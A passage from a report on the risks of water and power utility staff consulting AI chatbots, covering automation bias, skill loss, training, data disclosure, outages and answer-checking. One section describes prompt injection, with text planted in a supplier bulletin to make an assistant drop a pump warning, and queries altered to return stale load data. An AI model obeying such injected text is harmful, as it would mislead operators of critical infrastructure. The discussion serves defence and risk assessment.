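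No experiment supports the specific jump from 30% to 80%, but there is some evidence for an increase. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students checked less and followed more wrong advice if they had never seen the aid fail. But a longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference, so a better model might reduce people's checking less than in the example.

#### When the multiplication fails

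Multiplying the averages assumes that the later barriers stop the errors staff miss as often as they stop errors in general. Often they won't, because an error that looks reasonable to a person also tends to fall within the limits an engineer programmed.

Suppose that 20 of the first model's 40 wrong answers are blatant, like a pump start level of 21 metres, and 20 are plausible, like 2.1 metres. Staff miss 10% of the blatant errors and 50% of the plausible ones, which still averages 30%. The barriers let through 2% of blatant errors and 18% of plausible ones, which still averages 10%. The calculation becomes

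(20 × 0.10 × 0.02) + (20 × 0.50 × 0.18) = 0.04 + 1.80 = 1.84.

That is about 50% more than 1.2, although none of the averages has changed. Nearly all the harm comes from plausible errors. A utility that tested its staff and its interlocks separately, each with a mix of obvious and plausible errors, would measure the 30% and 10% correctly but still underestimate the risk.

The factors can also get worse at the same time. A storm brings more alarms and more questions for the chatbot, many about unusual conditions in which a model is more likely to be wrong. It also leaves staff with less time to check its answers and fewer colleagues free to help. A yearly average hides this because most of the year is quiet.

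### How often operators err on their own

The calculation includes the harm that wrong advice causes but leaves out the harm that good advice prevents. Operators also make mistakes without chatbots. In the formaldehyde simulation, some participants who had only paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms used the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm mattered most. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did so while other alarms were sounding.

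Experienced crews have their own biases. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, re-examined data from two reactor scenarios at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. They point out that little is known about whether procedures and checklists reduce or amplify such biases in an emergency, so it is rather unclear how a chatbot compares with the existing alternatives.

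The first model in the example leads staff to a wrong decision in 0.6% of consultations (2% × 30%) before the later barriers act. The chatbot makes the plant safer if the same staff would have been wrong in 1% of those cases without it, but more dangerous if they would have been wrong in only 0.3%. The 0.6% figure assumes that staff never go wrong when the chatbot is right, so it slightly understates their error rate with the chatbot.

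Data from Manzey and colleagues' experiment allow a rough version of this comparison. Students without an aid got about 9% of ordinary faults wrong. Students with an aid got almost none wrong when the aid was right, but 43% wrong when it was not. If the aid is wrong in a share *p* of cases, aided students err in about 0.43*p* of all cases. On these figures, the aid reduces mistakes overall unless *p* is more than about 0.21, or roughly one case in five.

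Seven recent language models were wrong more than a third of the time on Kim's fault-diagnosis test, well above the one-in-five threshold, although they would presumably do much better on routine questions. The threshold is also only approximate. It comes from the first failure of an aid that had always been right, and people would surely check an aid more carefully if it failed every fifth time. It also gives all mistakes equal weight, although an aid that prevents twenty harmless errors but causes one flood has not made the plant safer.

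Overloaded operators are more likely to err without help, so they have more to gain from a chatbot, but they are also less likely to check its answers. To find out which effect is larger, a utility would have to give its own operators the same simulated alarms with and without the chatbot, on a quiet shift and on a busy one.

### Loss of skill

Overreliance causes harm when the model is wrong. Loss of skill also causes harm when the model is unavailable and the operator has to work without it. The two problems make each other worse, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. An operator who has calculated chlorine doses by hand for years will probably sense that 126 pounds is too high, while one who has always asked a chatbot may not, and will miss more of its errors.

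CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in their joint guidance of December 2025 that heavy reliance on AI may cause OT staff to lose the manual skills they need during AI failures or system outages. The guidance includes no measurements of this skill loss.

Manzey and colleagues measured loss of skill, but only over a very short period. After two hours with the aid, their students had to diagnose and manage faults alone again. None of the groups had become significantly worse at finding the right diagnosis. Students who had carried out the corrective steps themselves, with the aid only advising, were considerably better at keeping the oxygen level within range during a repair than before they had the aid. Students whose aid had carried out the steps for them were slightly worse at this. The researchers call the evidence weak and describe earlier research on the subject as mixed.

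The result is consistent with people keeping the skills they continue to practise. An operator who takes advice from a chatbot still works the pumps and valves, so those skills should survive. The skills at risk are those the chatbot takes over, such as interpreting alarms, remembering where to find procedures, or calculating doses. However, the students' diagnostic skill did not decline during the experiment, which lasted only two days and cannot show what happens after five years.

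Recruits may never learn a skill that a chatbot performs from their first day, and refresher drills will not help someone who never had the skill. This concern is more pressing because many power and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement, according to CyberScoop's coverage of the joint guidance.

#### Running a plant by hand

Many industrial sites may already struggle to run without their control systems, regardless of how AI affects their staff. In 2026, the SANS Institute asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said yes, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. In a smaller, separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to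 continue even if an attack took over all the business IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls.

The 40% figure calls for some caution. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) describes the respondents as industrial security professionals, who may not know what their plants' operators can do. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two figures do not show a decline, because having such a plan is different from being able to run a plant by hand for more than two days.

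The survey did not cover language models and provides no evidence that chatbots have reduced anyone's ability to run a plant. It is relevant because staff have to operate the plant manually when the control system fails, and an event that disables the control system may well disable the office network and the chatbot too. Staff who have come to rely on a chatbot to find procedures would then lose it when they have the most procedures to look up.

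Only a few people hold much of the knowledge they would need. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of organisations were using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats and anomalies. That could relieve the remaining experts of routine work, but it could also make it easier to leave their posts empty when they retire, and then nobody on site would be able to tell whether the AI was right.

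### Training operators to catch errors

Five kinds of training come up repeatedly: the basics of how AI works, checks against independent sensors, practice at manual operation, simulator exercises with deliberately wrong advice, and clear rules for use. Manual practice preserves skill, whereas the exercises with wrong advice are meant to improve error detection. Of the five, these exercises have the most direct experimental support.

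#### Practice with wrong advice

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then worked properly until the end, when it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed this final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, while the others made 92.0%.

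This is encouraging, and the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which failures during training also made people less complacent. But the numbers are small. If one more of the 44 students who had seen a failure had followed the wrong advice, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. The longest sessions lasted two hours, so the effect could fade by the following month. The students also met the same kind of failure both times, a wrong diagnosis from the same aid, whereas a chatbot can make different kinds of error, such as getting a unit wrong or leaving out a valve.

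A utility that copied the idea should include plausible errors and omissions among the bad answers, because an error such as a start level of 21 metres trains operators to catch only what the controller would reject anyway. The exercise would also need good answers. If five of twenty answers are wrong, an operator who rejects all twenty catches every error but also discards fifteen good answers. Scoring only the errors caught would reward this and train operators to rely on the model too little.

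#### AI basics

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching OT staff AI fundamentals so that they can interpret and validate a model's output. An operator who knows that a chatbot has no access to the pump settings unless someone supplies them has a reason to ask where it got a figure such as 2.1 metres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a potential remedy for automation bias.

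Knowing in general that a tool can be wrong is not enough. The students in both simulator experiments knew this, and the researchers had warned them to check, but many still followed the wrong diagnosis. Since every student got the warning, the experiments cannot show whether it helped. A good course would also go well beyond a warning and give operators practice with wrong advice, perhaps by letting them ask a chatbot about their own plant and find the mistakes.

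#### Independent sensors

The joint guidance also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the pumping scene, the current drawn by the first pump's motor might help staff tell whether the pump is moving sewage normally or is blocked. A nearby operator could also go and listen to the pump.

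The second source has to be independent of the answer. If the operator pasted the level reading into the chatbot, checking the answer against that same reading confirms only that the chatbot copied it correctly.

The eleven students who looked at the readings but missed the conflict with the advice had all the information they needed, so training them to consult more instruments would not have helped. One possible remedy is for operators to write down, before they look at an instrument, the reading they would expect if the advice were correct. This would make a mismatch harder to overlook, though these experiments did not test it.

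The guidance also suggests having operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output. A language model will readily supply an explanation, but the explanation is more generated text and may make a wrong answer more convincing. The two agencies say it is an open question whether explainability tools are adequate for OT.

#### Manual drills

Drills in manual operation protect against loss of skill and prepare staff for an outage. Muncaster reports that SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. In the smaller SANS survey, 83% of executives said their organisations require enterprise IT security staff to attend discussion-based exercises, but only 58% said the same of plant managers and frontline engineers and operators.

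Organisations that test their plans yearly and fully include control systems in their recovery planning expect to recover faster. Zorz reports that 46% of them said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments. Organisations that run regular drills may also have more money and staff, which would help them recover even without the drills.

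None of this measures whether drills make people better at catching a chatbot's errors. They plausibly do, because an operator who has recently set the chlorine feed by hand remembers what a normal figure looks like. A small utility could run an inexpensive drill by handling one routine alarm a week without the chatbot, then comparing the chatbot's answer with the operator's decision.

#### Rules for use

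CISA and ASD's ACSC want clear operating procedures that set out who does what when AI is involved, and what to do if its output is invalid. They also state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Operators on shift need more specific instructions. DC Water's guide to ChatGPT covers verification, but mostly for office work. A rule for the control room might allow staff to ask a chatbot what an alarm means, but require them to take any set point from the station's own documents.

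The formaldehyde simulation gives some evidence of how well people follow rules. Participants had instructions to deal only with critical alarms, yet they often dealt with others too, mainly when no critical alarm was active. Those who thought the AI and the written procedure conflicted lost time and became confused. A rule that the written procedure takes precedence would settle such conflicts in advance, but operators would then have to reject the AI's advice even when the procedure is out of date.

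*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a compulsory pause. Whenever people's trust in an AI was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation, which gave them time to consider the advice when they were most inclined to accept it. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, shown before the recommendation when trust was low, had little effect.

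A utility can build such a pause into its own procedure, though not into a public chatbot. For example, it can require the operator to read the proposed change aloud, along with the current value and the nearest limit. In the pumping example, the operator would have said that the second pump would start at 2.1 metres and stop at 2.0. Most set point changes can wait the ten seconds this takes, and when one cannot, the operator has no time to consult a chatbot either.

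## Data disclosure and dependence on the provider

Suppose the chatbot at the pumping station had asked for the second pump's stop level and then suggested a sensible start level of 2.4 metres. The operator would still have described part of a sewer system to an outside company, trusted whatever web pages the chatbot had used, and relied on a service that might be down on the next wet night. More accurate models do not remove these risks and may increase them, because people use a good tool more.

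### What a prompt reveals

A question about an alarm usually reveals little. The operator's prompt disclosed a water level and the number of pumps, which would be of little use to an attacker who didn't know which station they belonged to. Attachments are more serious, because an engineer who wants help with a fault may upload a network diagram, a listing of control logic or a month of flow records. An outsider could learn from the diagram which machines can reach each other, and from the control logic what makes a pump trip. The flow records show when demand peaks and could help someone estimate how long the tanks would last if the pumps stopped.

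Diagrams and control logic uploaded to a provider remain sensitive for years because control systems rarely change, whereas a utility can replace a leaked password in minutes. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with partners in several countries, gives the example of knowing that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. An attacker with that kind of detail can build malware for a particular plant and test it in advance. According to the guide, such engineering data is unlikely to change in five years and may last for 20 or more.

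Pressures, voltages and flows go out of date faster. They still have some value to an attacker, and CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), warns that a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer. A model seems unlikely to repeat a single set point to a stranger, because it is a tiny part of the training set. It seems more likely to repeat a document that many employees upload repeatedly.

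*Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how stolen readings could help an intruder carry out a false data injection attack, which feeds the control room false measurements that look genuine. The attack requires at least partial knowledge of the grid's current condition, which outsiders have traditionally found hard to get. Ruan and colleagues worry that if many departments of a power company can query the same model, an intruder who gains access to it could query it for this information. They were writing about purpose-built models, but a commercial chatbot's saved history carries a similar risk, because anyone who takes over an engineer's account can read months of questions about the plant.

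They suggest altering the data so that it still serves its legitimate purpose but is useless for an attack. The pumping-station operator, for example, could give the chatbot the levels but leave out the station's name, equipment tags and software versions. This works well for simple questions, but less well when the answer depends on local detail, such as the stop level that the operator in the original scene left out. Explaining more about the plant is likely to improve the answer, but it also gives the provider more information.

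### Consumer and business accounts

How a provider handles a submitted prompt depends more on the type of account than on the model. The table gives the main terms for the two best-known services.

| Account | Does the provider train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | Yes, unless the user turns this off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
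| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the company sets (at least 90 days) |
| Claude Free, Pro or Max | Only if the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |

The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which does not apply to the company's business services. The five-year retention period is as long as ASD's ACSC expects engineering data to stay the same, so a control diagram that an engineer uploads today could still be accurate when Anthropic deletes it.

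Opting out of training has gaps that a busy operator could easily miss. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a user who has opted out but clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may release the entire conversation for training. An operator could do this just by marking an answer about a pump as wrong. OpenAI also runs "Trusted Access" programmes for more sensitive work. In sessions under one of these, Daybreak, it may train on content from a personal account even when the user has opted out, which it says strengthens safeguards against cyber misuse. An engineer who used such a session to look for weaknesses in a controller would be sharing information that a utility especially wants to protect.

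A business account largely removes the risk that the provider will train on an operator's data, but the provider may still store it. OpenAI, for example, saves business chats by default until the user deletes them. A breach also remains possible. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, mentions that a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT leaked some users' names, email addresses and payment details.

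OpenAI lists the reasons authorised staff and contractors may read chats from consumer accounts, including abuse investigations, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. It stores content in the United States and elsewhere, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with any model that an outside party hosts, which, taken literally, covers business accounts too. Rules on protected grid information may also forbid some uploads.

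CISA has had difficulty with such a rule itself. In a letter to the agency's acting director, US senator Chuck Grassley (2026) cited a Politico report that the director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The agency replied that the director had used ChatGPT under an authorised temporary exception and that it otherwise blocks the service by default, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026). Although these documents concerned contracts rather than plants, utilities are likely to face similar requests from their own managers, and granting exceptions can let sensitive data past a block.

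Blocking public chatbots may also push staff to use them on their phones. ASD's ACSC asks whether people who work with OT have usable tools, so that they don't have to save information in inappropriate places to finish a job. If a utility bans public chatbots without offering an alternative, staff may disclose the same information without the utility having a record of it.

### AI companies ask for SCADA logs

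Many US water utilities are public bodies, so AI companies can seek their operating data more directly, by requesting records under state law. On 4 June 2026, WaterISAC's *Safeguarding Sensitive Operational Information* (2026), an advisory issued jointly with the American Water Works Association, warned that AI service providers had sent utilities several such requests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued its own notice, which Tennessee's state government reposted on 5 June.

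One company wanted every SCADA log from 2026, covering water treatment, distribution and wastewater. The request also specified daily or hourly records of:

- water flowing in and out
- water quality, such as turbidity, pH, dissolved oxygen and conductivity
- reservoir and tank levels
- energy consumption or equipment run-times

According to WaterISAC, the company seemed to know which data historian the utility used. Neither notice names the companies, and WaterISAC says it is unclear how they would use the data. A firm that wanted to train a forecasting model would ask for similar records, so the requests may not have been hostile.

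The main concern in both notices is aggregation. One utility's tank levels may appear harmless, but records from many utilities could reveal shared patterns and vulnerabilities that someone might use to disrupt service. EPA advised utilities to assess how sensitive the requested information is, then decide whether and under what conditions to respond, within their state's information protection laws. WaterISAC referred them to a 2019 guide to each state's exemptions and asked them to report similar requests. AMWA, an association of large water utilities, told its members to consult a lawyer before releasing anything.

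These records requests show that AI companies want this kind of data, and that regulators consider it sensitive even when nobody has asked for passwords or network diagrams. The requests did not involve leaks from chatbots, and they are not evidence that any provider has combined utilities' prompts. A utility that refuses such a request should also check whether its staff are pasting the same logs into a chatbot, a day's worth at a time.

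### Text that changes the answer

A chatbot that searches the web or reads attached files adds the text it finds to the operator's question, and nothing reliably separates material to analyse from instructions to follow. Someone who controls a document or web page can therefore include wording that alters the answer, an attack known as prompt injection.

A false manual would mislead a human reader too, but text injected into one document can also affect how a model treats other, accurate documents. For example, wording in a supplier's bulletin could cause an assistant to leave a warning about pump 2 out of the shift summary, even though the log is correct.

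Ruan and colleagues describe a related attack, in which someone changes the question before it reaches the model, or the answer on its way back. An operator who asks for "real-time load" might get historical load instead. Yesterday's figure could be a real measurement, in the right units and within the normal range, but on a hot afternoon it could still lead the operator to schedule too little generation.

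Attacks that plant text in a source the assistant uses get around the usual defences because the attacker never touches the control network. But they are an unreliable way to produce a particular result. The attacker has to get the text into the source and guess what an operator will ask and when, and the attack still fails if the operator doesn't act on the answer or an interlock intervenes. Causing confusion is easier because it depends less on chance.

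*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides attacks of this kind into preconditions, execution and impact. Compromising an outside source of information can be a precondition, and injecting the text is the execution. In the paper's analysis of a healthcare assistant, many threats passed through a few shared points, so defending one point could block several attacks. For a utility, an obvious point to defend is the list of sources an assistant may read and the people who can edit those sources, but a public chatbot with open web search has no such list.

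None of these sources documents a case at a power or water utility. Ruan and colleagues discuss potential threats, Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse a model of a healthcare system, and CISA names prompt injection as a risk without citing an incident. The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because an operator who received a manipulated answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

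### When the service fails or changes

On 25 November 2026, ChatGPT users on various plans encountered more errors than usual for 4 hours and 24 minutes (11:49 to 16:13 UTC), most of the morning on the US east coast, according to *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026). IsAIDownNow, an independent tracker that links to OpenAI's own status updates, also recorded 78 minutes of problems at Anthropic two days earlier in *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Some requests still succeeded during both incidents.

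Switching to another Claude model would not have reliably avoided the Claude incident, because Anthropic's status page listed five current models by name and "other Claude models" as affected. The incident also affected the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, so a utility might have lost an assistant it did not know ran on Claude. A second provider would have helped on both days, since the two incidents did not overlap.

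For advisory use, a short outage at a random time matters little. One 4.4-hour outage a year makes the chatbot unavailable 0.05% of the time. If a utility has ten emergencies a year, each with one moment when the operator needs an answer, an outage will coincide with such a moment about once in 200 years. Even with fifty such outages a year, this would happen only once in four years. But if one emergency in ten is a storm that also cuts the utility's internet connection, the chatbot will be unavailable in one emergency a year, however reliable the provider is. Ruan and colleagues point out that an attacker could also flood a model with requests to make it unavailable when operators need it most.

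Operators notice an outage, but they may not notice when a provider replaces or adjusts the model behind a familiar chat window. Suppose a utility tests a chatbot on 100 of its own questions and finds five wrong answers. Staff learn to be careful with those five. The provider then switches to a model that gets only three wrong, but the old model answered two of those three correctly. Staff now trust the wrong answers to those two questions because the chatbot answered them correctly in the earlier test.

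Language models change faster than utility plants. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their power-flow problems in January 2026, and by November, Anthropic's status page listed Sonnet 5.5. Business services may let a customer stay on a named version, but only until the provider withdraws it. The utility then has to repeat its tests on the replacement. If the old model had contributed to an incident, investigators could read the saved conversation but could no longer ask that model the same question.

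Providers can also restrict what a model will do or whom they serve. A filter meant to stop attackers might block an engineer's legitimate question about bypassing an interlock for maintenance. CISA adds that a company based abroad may have to follow its own government's directions, even against a customer's interests. The guidance recommends contracts that require vendors to describe their AI features and disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, but an employee with a free account has no such contract.

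### One mistake at many utilities

Utilities that use the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 500 utilities ask the model a question it answers wrongly 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about five utilities get a wrong answer each time. If the errors are completely shared, all 500 get a wrong answer about one time in 100, and none do otherwise. The average is five in both cases, but when only five utilities are in trouble, their neighbours can lend them crews and equipment, which isn't possible when all 500 are in trouble at once.

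Real errors would fall between these extremes. Operators word their questions differently, models generate answers with some randomness, and each plant has its own limits and alarms. An error in a printed manual can also affect many utilities, although a new model reaches all its users much sooner than a new edition does. A provider that learns of an error can correct it for everyone at once.

Using several providers gives less protection against shared mistakes than against service outages. In the grid-planning test by Konjicija and Peleš, models from four companies all missed the same serious grid outage, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between a chatbot and a flow meter.

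### Running a model on site

The usual answer to these problems is to run an open-weight model on the utility's own computers, as Fu and Gabriel's gas-plant assistant does. Prompts then stay on the premises, the model changes only when the utility changes it, and a provider's outage doesn't affect it. This offers less protection against manipulated content, because an on-site model can still read an altered document from a supplier. It also does little to prevent shared mistakes if many utilities download the same model.

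Running an open model locally has drawbacks in quality and hardware requirements. Smaller open models did worse than commercial ones in the water-engineering test by Hu and colleagues. Larger open models should narrow that gap, but they need more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes. Engineers can compress them to about half a byte each, or 16 gigabytes in total, usually with some loss of accuracy, and the model may then fit on a good workstation. A model with 600 billion parameters needs 300 gigabytes even after compression, which requires a specialised server.

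The system also needs maintenance. CISA advises utilities to consider whether they have the capacity to maintain AI, including the extra hardware and security it requires. Moia and colleagues note that language-model systems inherit the vulnerabilities of ordinary software, so the server needs regular patches. If nobody updates the model, it cannot change without warning, but its knowledge becomes outdated, and it may keep giving a dosing limit that the regulator has since replaced.

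Some invented prices show why the size of the utility matters. An on-site server that costs $30,000 and lasts five years costs $6,000 a year, and a tenth of an engineer's time might add $12,000. A commercial licence at $30 a month costs $360 per person per year. The on-site system is cheaper for more than 50 users ($18,000 ÷ $360), provided one server can handle them all. A utility with ten users would pay $3,600 a year for licences, a fifth of the on-site cost, and would probably get a stronger model.

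Small utilities also have the fewest people to do the work. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* observes that larger water systems can more easily update technology and hire security specialists. Starks (2026) reports in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* that the director of WaterISAC named poor security habits at smaller utilities among the sector's main weaknesses. A neglected server in a town's pump house would hold the same diagrams as a large provider's data centre and could well be easier to break into.

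For a small utility, a business account with training turned off is probably the better choice for general questions, as long as staff keep diagrams, control logic and detailed logs out of it. A large utility might run a modest model on site for those files and use a commercial one for everything else. Several small utilities could also share a server and the person who maintains it, but a server failure would affect all of them.

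Staff need to be able to work without the model, wherever it runs. ASD's ACSC suggests that security systems in critical plants may need to be "black-start compliant", meaning that they do not hinder a restart after a complete loss of electricity. The same test suits a chatbot. If the restart procedure is available only through one that needs mains power, the crew cannot read it until the power is back. A printed copy in the control room avoids this problem.

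## Checking a model's answer before acting on it

Wherever a model runs, someone has to decide whether to act on its answer. Staff can't check every sentence a chatbot writes, and most sentences don't need it, so it makes sense to base the amount of checking on the harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong set point can send sewage into the street, so it needs more checking than the monthly report, where a clumsy phrase does little harm.

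### Grading by consequence

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), written at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, sets out a way for companies that transmit and distribute electricity to check a model's answer before acting on it. The paper covers every kind of AI, not just language models.

An assessment of an AI system can start with three properties. Accuracy is how often its output is correct, including when the data is poor or the grid is in trouble. Availability is the share of time it works. Delay is the time from collecting the data to delivering a usable answer. Which property matters most depends on the job. If a tool that locates faults on buried cables is inaccurate, a crew digs in the wrong place, but if it is unavailable, staff can probably find the fault by hand. A tool that detects fallen power lines has to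 be fast because a fallen line can start a wildfire, whereas a planning study can wait.

They then judge what a failure would do, using nine criteria:

- how many customers lose power, and for how long
- whether anyone could be hurt or killed
- whether equipment can return to service quickly or needs replacing
- loss of private data
- loss of critical data
- cost, from a small loss to bankruptcy
- the effect on standard measures of grid reliability
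- damage to the utility's reputation
- whether staff can still work out what the system is doing

The researchers give each use of AI an overall grade. They also grade the downsides of not using AI, on the same criteria, because working by hand can be slow and people make mistakes too.

| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
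| Validating models and shared data | Moderate | Not graded |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Fault detection scores high in both columns, so a utility has reason to use AI for it and to check the results carefully. Errors in autonomous control have the worst possible consequences, and going without AI there is only a moderate loss, so a utility can reasonably wait to adopt it.

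These grades are judgements. Stewart and colleagues don't estimate how often any of the failures happen or give a formula for combining the nine criteria into one grade, so two careful teams could grade the same use differently. They acknowledge that a use graded "moderate" at one utility may deserve "high" at another. The first column describes what could happen if someone attacked the AI, for instance by feeding it false sensor data, rather than what happens when it makes an ordinary mistake. None of the graded uses is a chatbot that advises an operator.

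The nine criteria still carry over fairly well, but they probably give too little weight to whether a mistake can be undone. An operator who can reverse a change has a second chance to notice the error. Changing a pump's start level might wear out a motor or, at worst, cause a local overflow, and the operator can change it back in seconds. Opening a reservoir gate too far could drown someone downstream, and the released water can't be recovered.

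### Six checks

Once staff know how serious a mistake would be, they can choose among the checks below. The times are rough estimates that assume the site keeps its documents in order.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim to the controlling document | Invented facts, outdated limits | Errors in the document itself | 2–10 minutes |
| Recalculate with ordinary software | Arithmetic and unit errors | Wrong inputs | 1–5 minutes with a prepared spreadsheet |
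| Simulate the action | Overloads, side effects | Anything the simulator leaves out | Seconds to hours, after months of building it |
| Compare independent instruments | False beliefs about the plant's present state | Later effects of the action | Seconds on screen, half an hour or more on site |
| Ask a second person to approve | Oversights, missing local knowledge | Errors that both people share | 5–30 minutes |
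| Log the prompt, answer and model version | Nothing at the time, but repeated errors later | Any use that staff don't log | Seconds if automatic, a minute or two by hand |

### Tracing a claim to its source

The controlling document is the approved, current version that staff have to follow. At the pumping station, it might be a one-page schedule of set points. An operator who looked up the second pump in that schedule would have found its stop level, 2.0 metres, next to its start level, and would probably have noticed the problem with 2.1 at once.

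The operator should read the source document, because a model can misquote it. A tool that links each claim to a paragraph shortens the search, but somebody still has to check whether the paragraph supports the claim. The operator has to read the whole procedure to find any step the model left out.

The document may also be out of date or incomplete. *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* rates assistants that retrieve documents as the most credible near-term design, provided they also have current information about the equipment, the incident and the necessary approvals.

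#### The GE Vernova assistant

An apparent source may be only a copy, as Fu and Gabriel found while building their assistant for two gas-fired power plants. Their employer, GE Vernova, supplies the plants' controllers. Outsiders can't repeat their tests because the control logic and the assistant's code are proprietary, but Fu and Gabriel are unusually frank about what failed.

Fu and Gabriel abandoned their first prototype, which used an image-interpreting model to copy one turbine controller's logic from its 6,979-page printout. Of the connections the model reported, 51% existed in the real logic (a precision of 0.51). This figure doesn't count the connections the model missed, which they could not measure.

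The errors had several causes. About 65% of the pages weren't diagrams, and the model extracted non-existent components from them. Labels on the printout didn't always match the controller's internal names. Because the model read one page at a time, it lost connections that continued on another page. A small trial had also made copying the logic equations look easier than it was, since the model copied 75% of them exactly on a sample of 100 pages but 36% over the full document.

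A small copying error can reverse the meaning of an equation. The October 2025 shutdown at one unit came from a rule that can be written as

(A or D) and (not B) and C.

Here A means that a valve is not in its commanded position, D is a latch that records this, and B and C are other turbine conditions. The image model sometimes dropped the "not" from equations. If it had dropped the "not" before B, an engineer would have looked for evidence that B was true, even though the shutdown could happen only if B was false.

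The direct export that replaced the printout lists the connections explicitly. Conventional software read its 168,220 rows in less than ten seconds on a laptop, whereas the image model had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end processors to process the printout, at a cost of about $124.

In a second prototype, the export supplied the logic, but a language model decided how to search it. The model was a tool-calling agent, which chose a search, read the result and chose again until it was ready to answer. Fu and Gabriel compared this agent with a version that used fixed search plans, one for each of eight types of question. Both versions used the same language model and data, and each answered 40 questions three times.

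| Measure | Tool-calling agent | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median time to answer | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average text processed per question | 24,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Overlap between repeated searches (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The correctness scores are the weakest of these results. Another language model marked the answers against software-generated references, and no independent engineer reviewed them. All 40 questions came from templates and concerned the logic around a single alarm. The overlap figures are more convincing because they don't depend on a judge. When asked the same question again, the agent often retrieved different parts of the logic, and it occasionally answered without searching. With fixed plans, a successful test of a search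 remains valid until the logic changes.

The version now in use at the two plants therefore divides the work between conventional software and a language model. The software builds a map of the logic from the export and rebuilds it after every configuration change. When an engineer asks a question, simple rules recognise common phrasings, and the language model classifies any other question or marks it as unsupported. If a name such as RUNG_1 occurs in several places, the engineer has to choose one. The software then follows the connections up to a set limit and records whether it had to stop early. The language model explains the result only after these steps are complete.

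The model can still misclassify a question, in which case the software retrieves correct evidence for the wrong question. How well the assistant helps engineers is unknown. Fu and Gabriel report one real shutdown that they replayed afterwards. They have no measurements of response times or plant availability, partly because the plants' own rules stop the assistant from sending usage data off site.

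### Recalculating with ordinary software

A utility can apply much the same division of labour to numbers. In the chlorine example, a spreadsheet with a labelled cell for flow in million gallons would have returned 33.4 pounds a day instead of the chatbot's 126. The operator has to take the flow from the meter or the daily report, because copying it from the chatbot's working would put the same 7.57 into the spreadsheet. An engineer might need an afternoon to prepare and test the spreadsheet, after which each check takes a minute or two.

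*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes building this check into grid tools. Trusted software would produce every number, and a "verification gate" would compare the result with physical and operating limits before the operator sees it. GridMind, an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory, works roughly this way. Argonne reports that GridMind consistently gave correct results on standard grid models with several language models, which suggests that the numbers depend more on the tools than on the choice of language model. Standard grid models don't have broken sensors or missing data, so a control room would be a harder test.

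This kind of gate can't detect when the model has run the wrong study. The two models that reported large savings in Konjicija and Peleš's test based them on real solver results, but they had changed which generators were running.

### Running the action in a simulator

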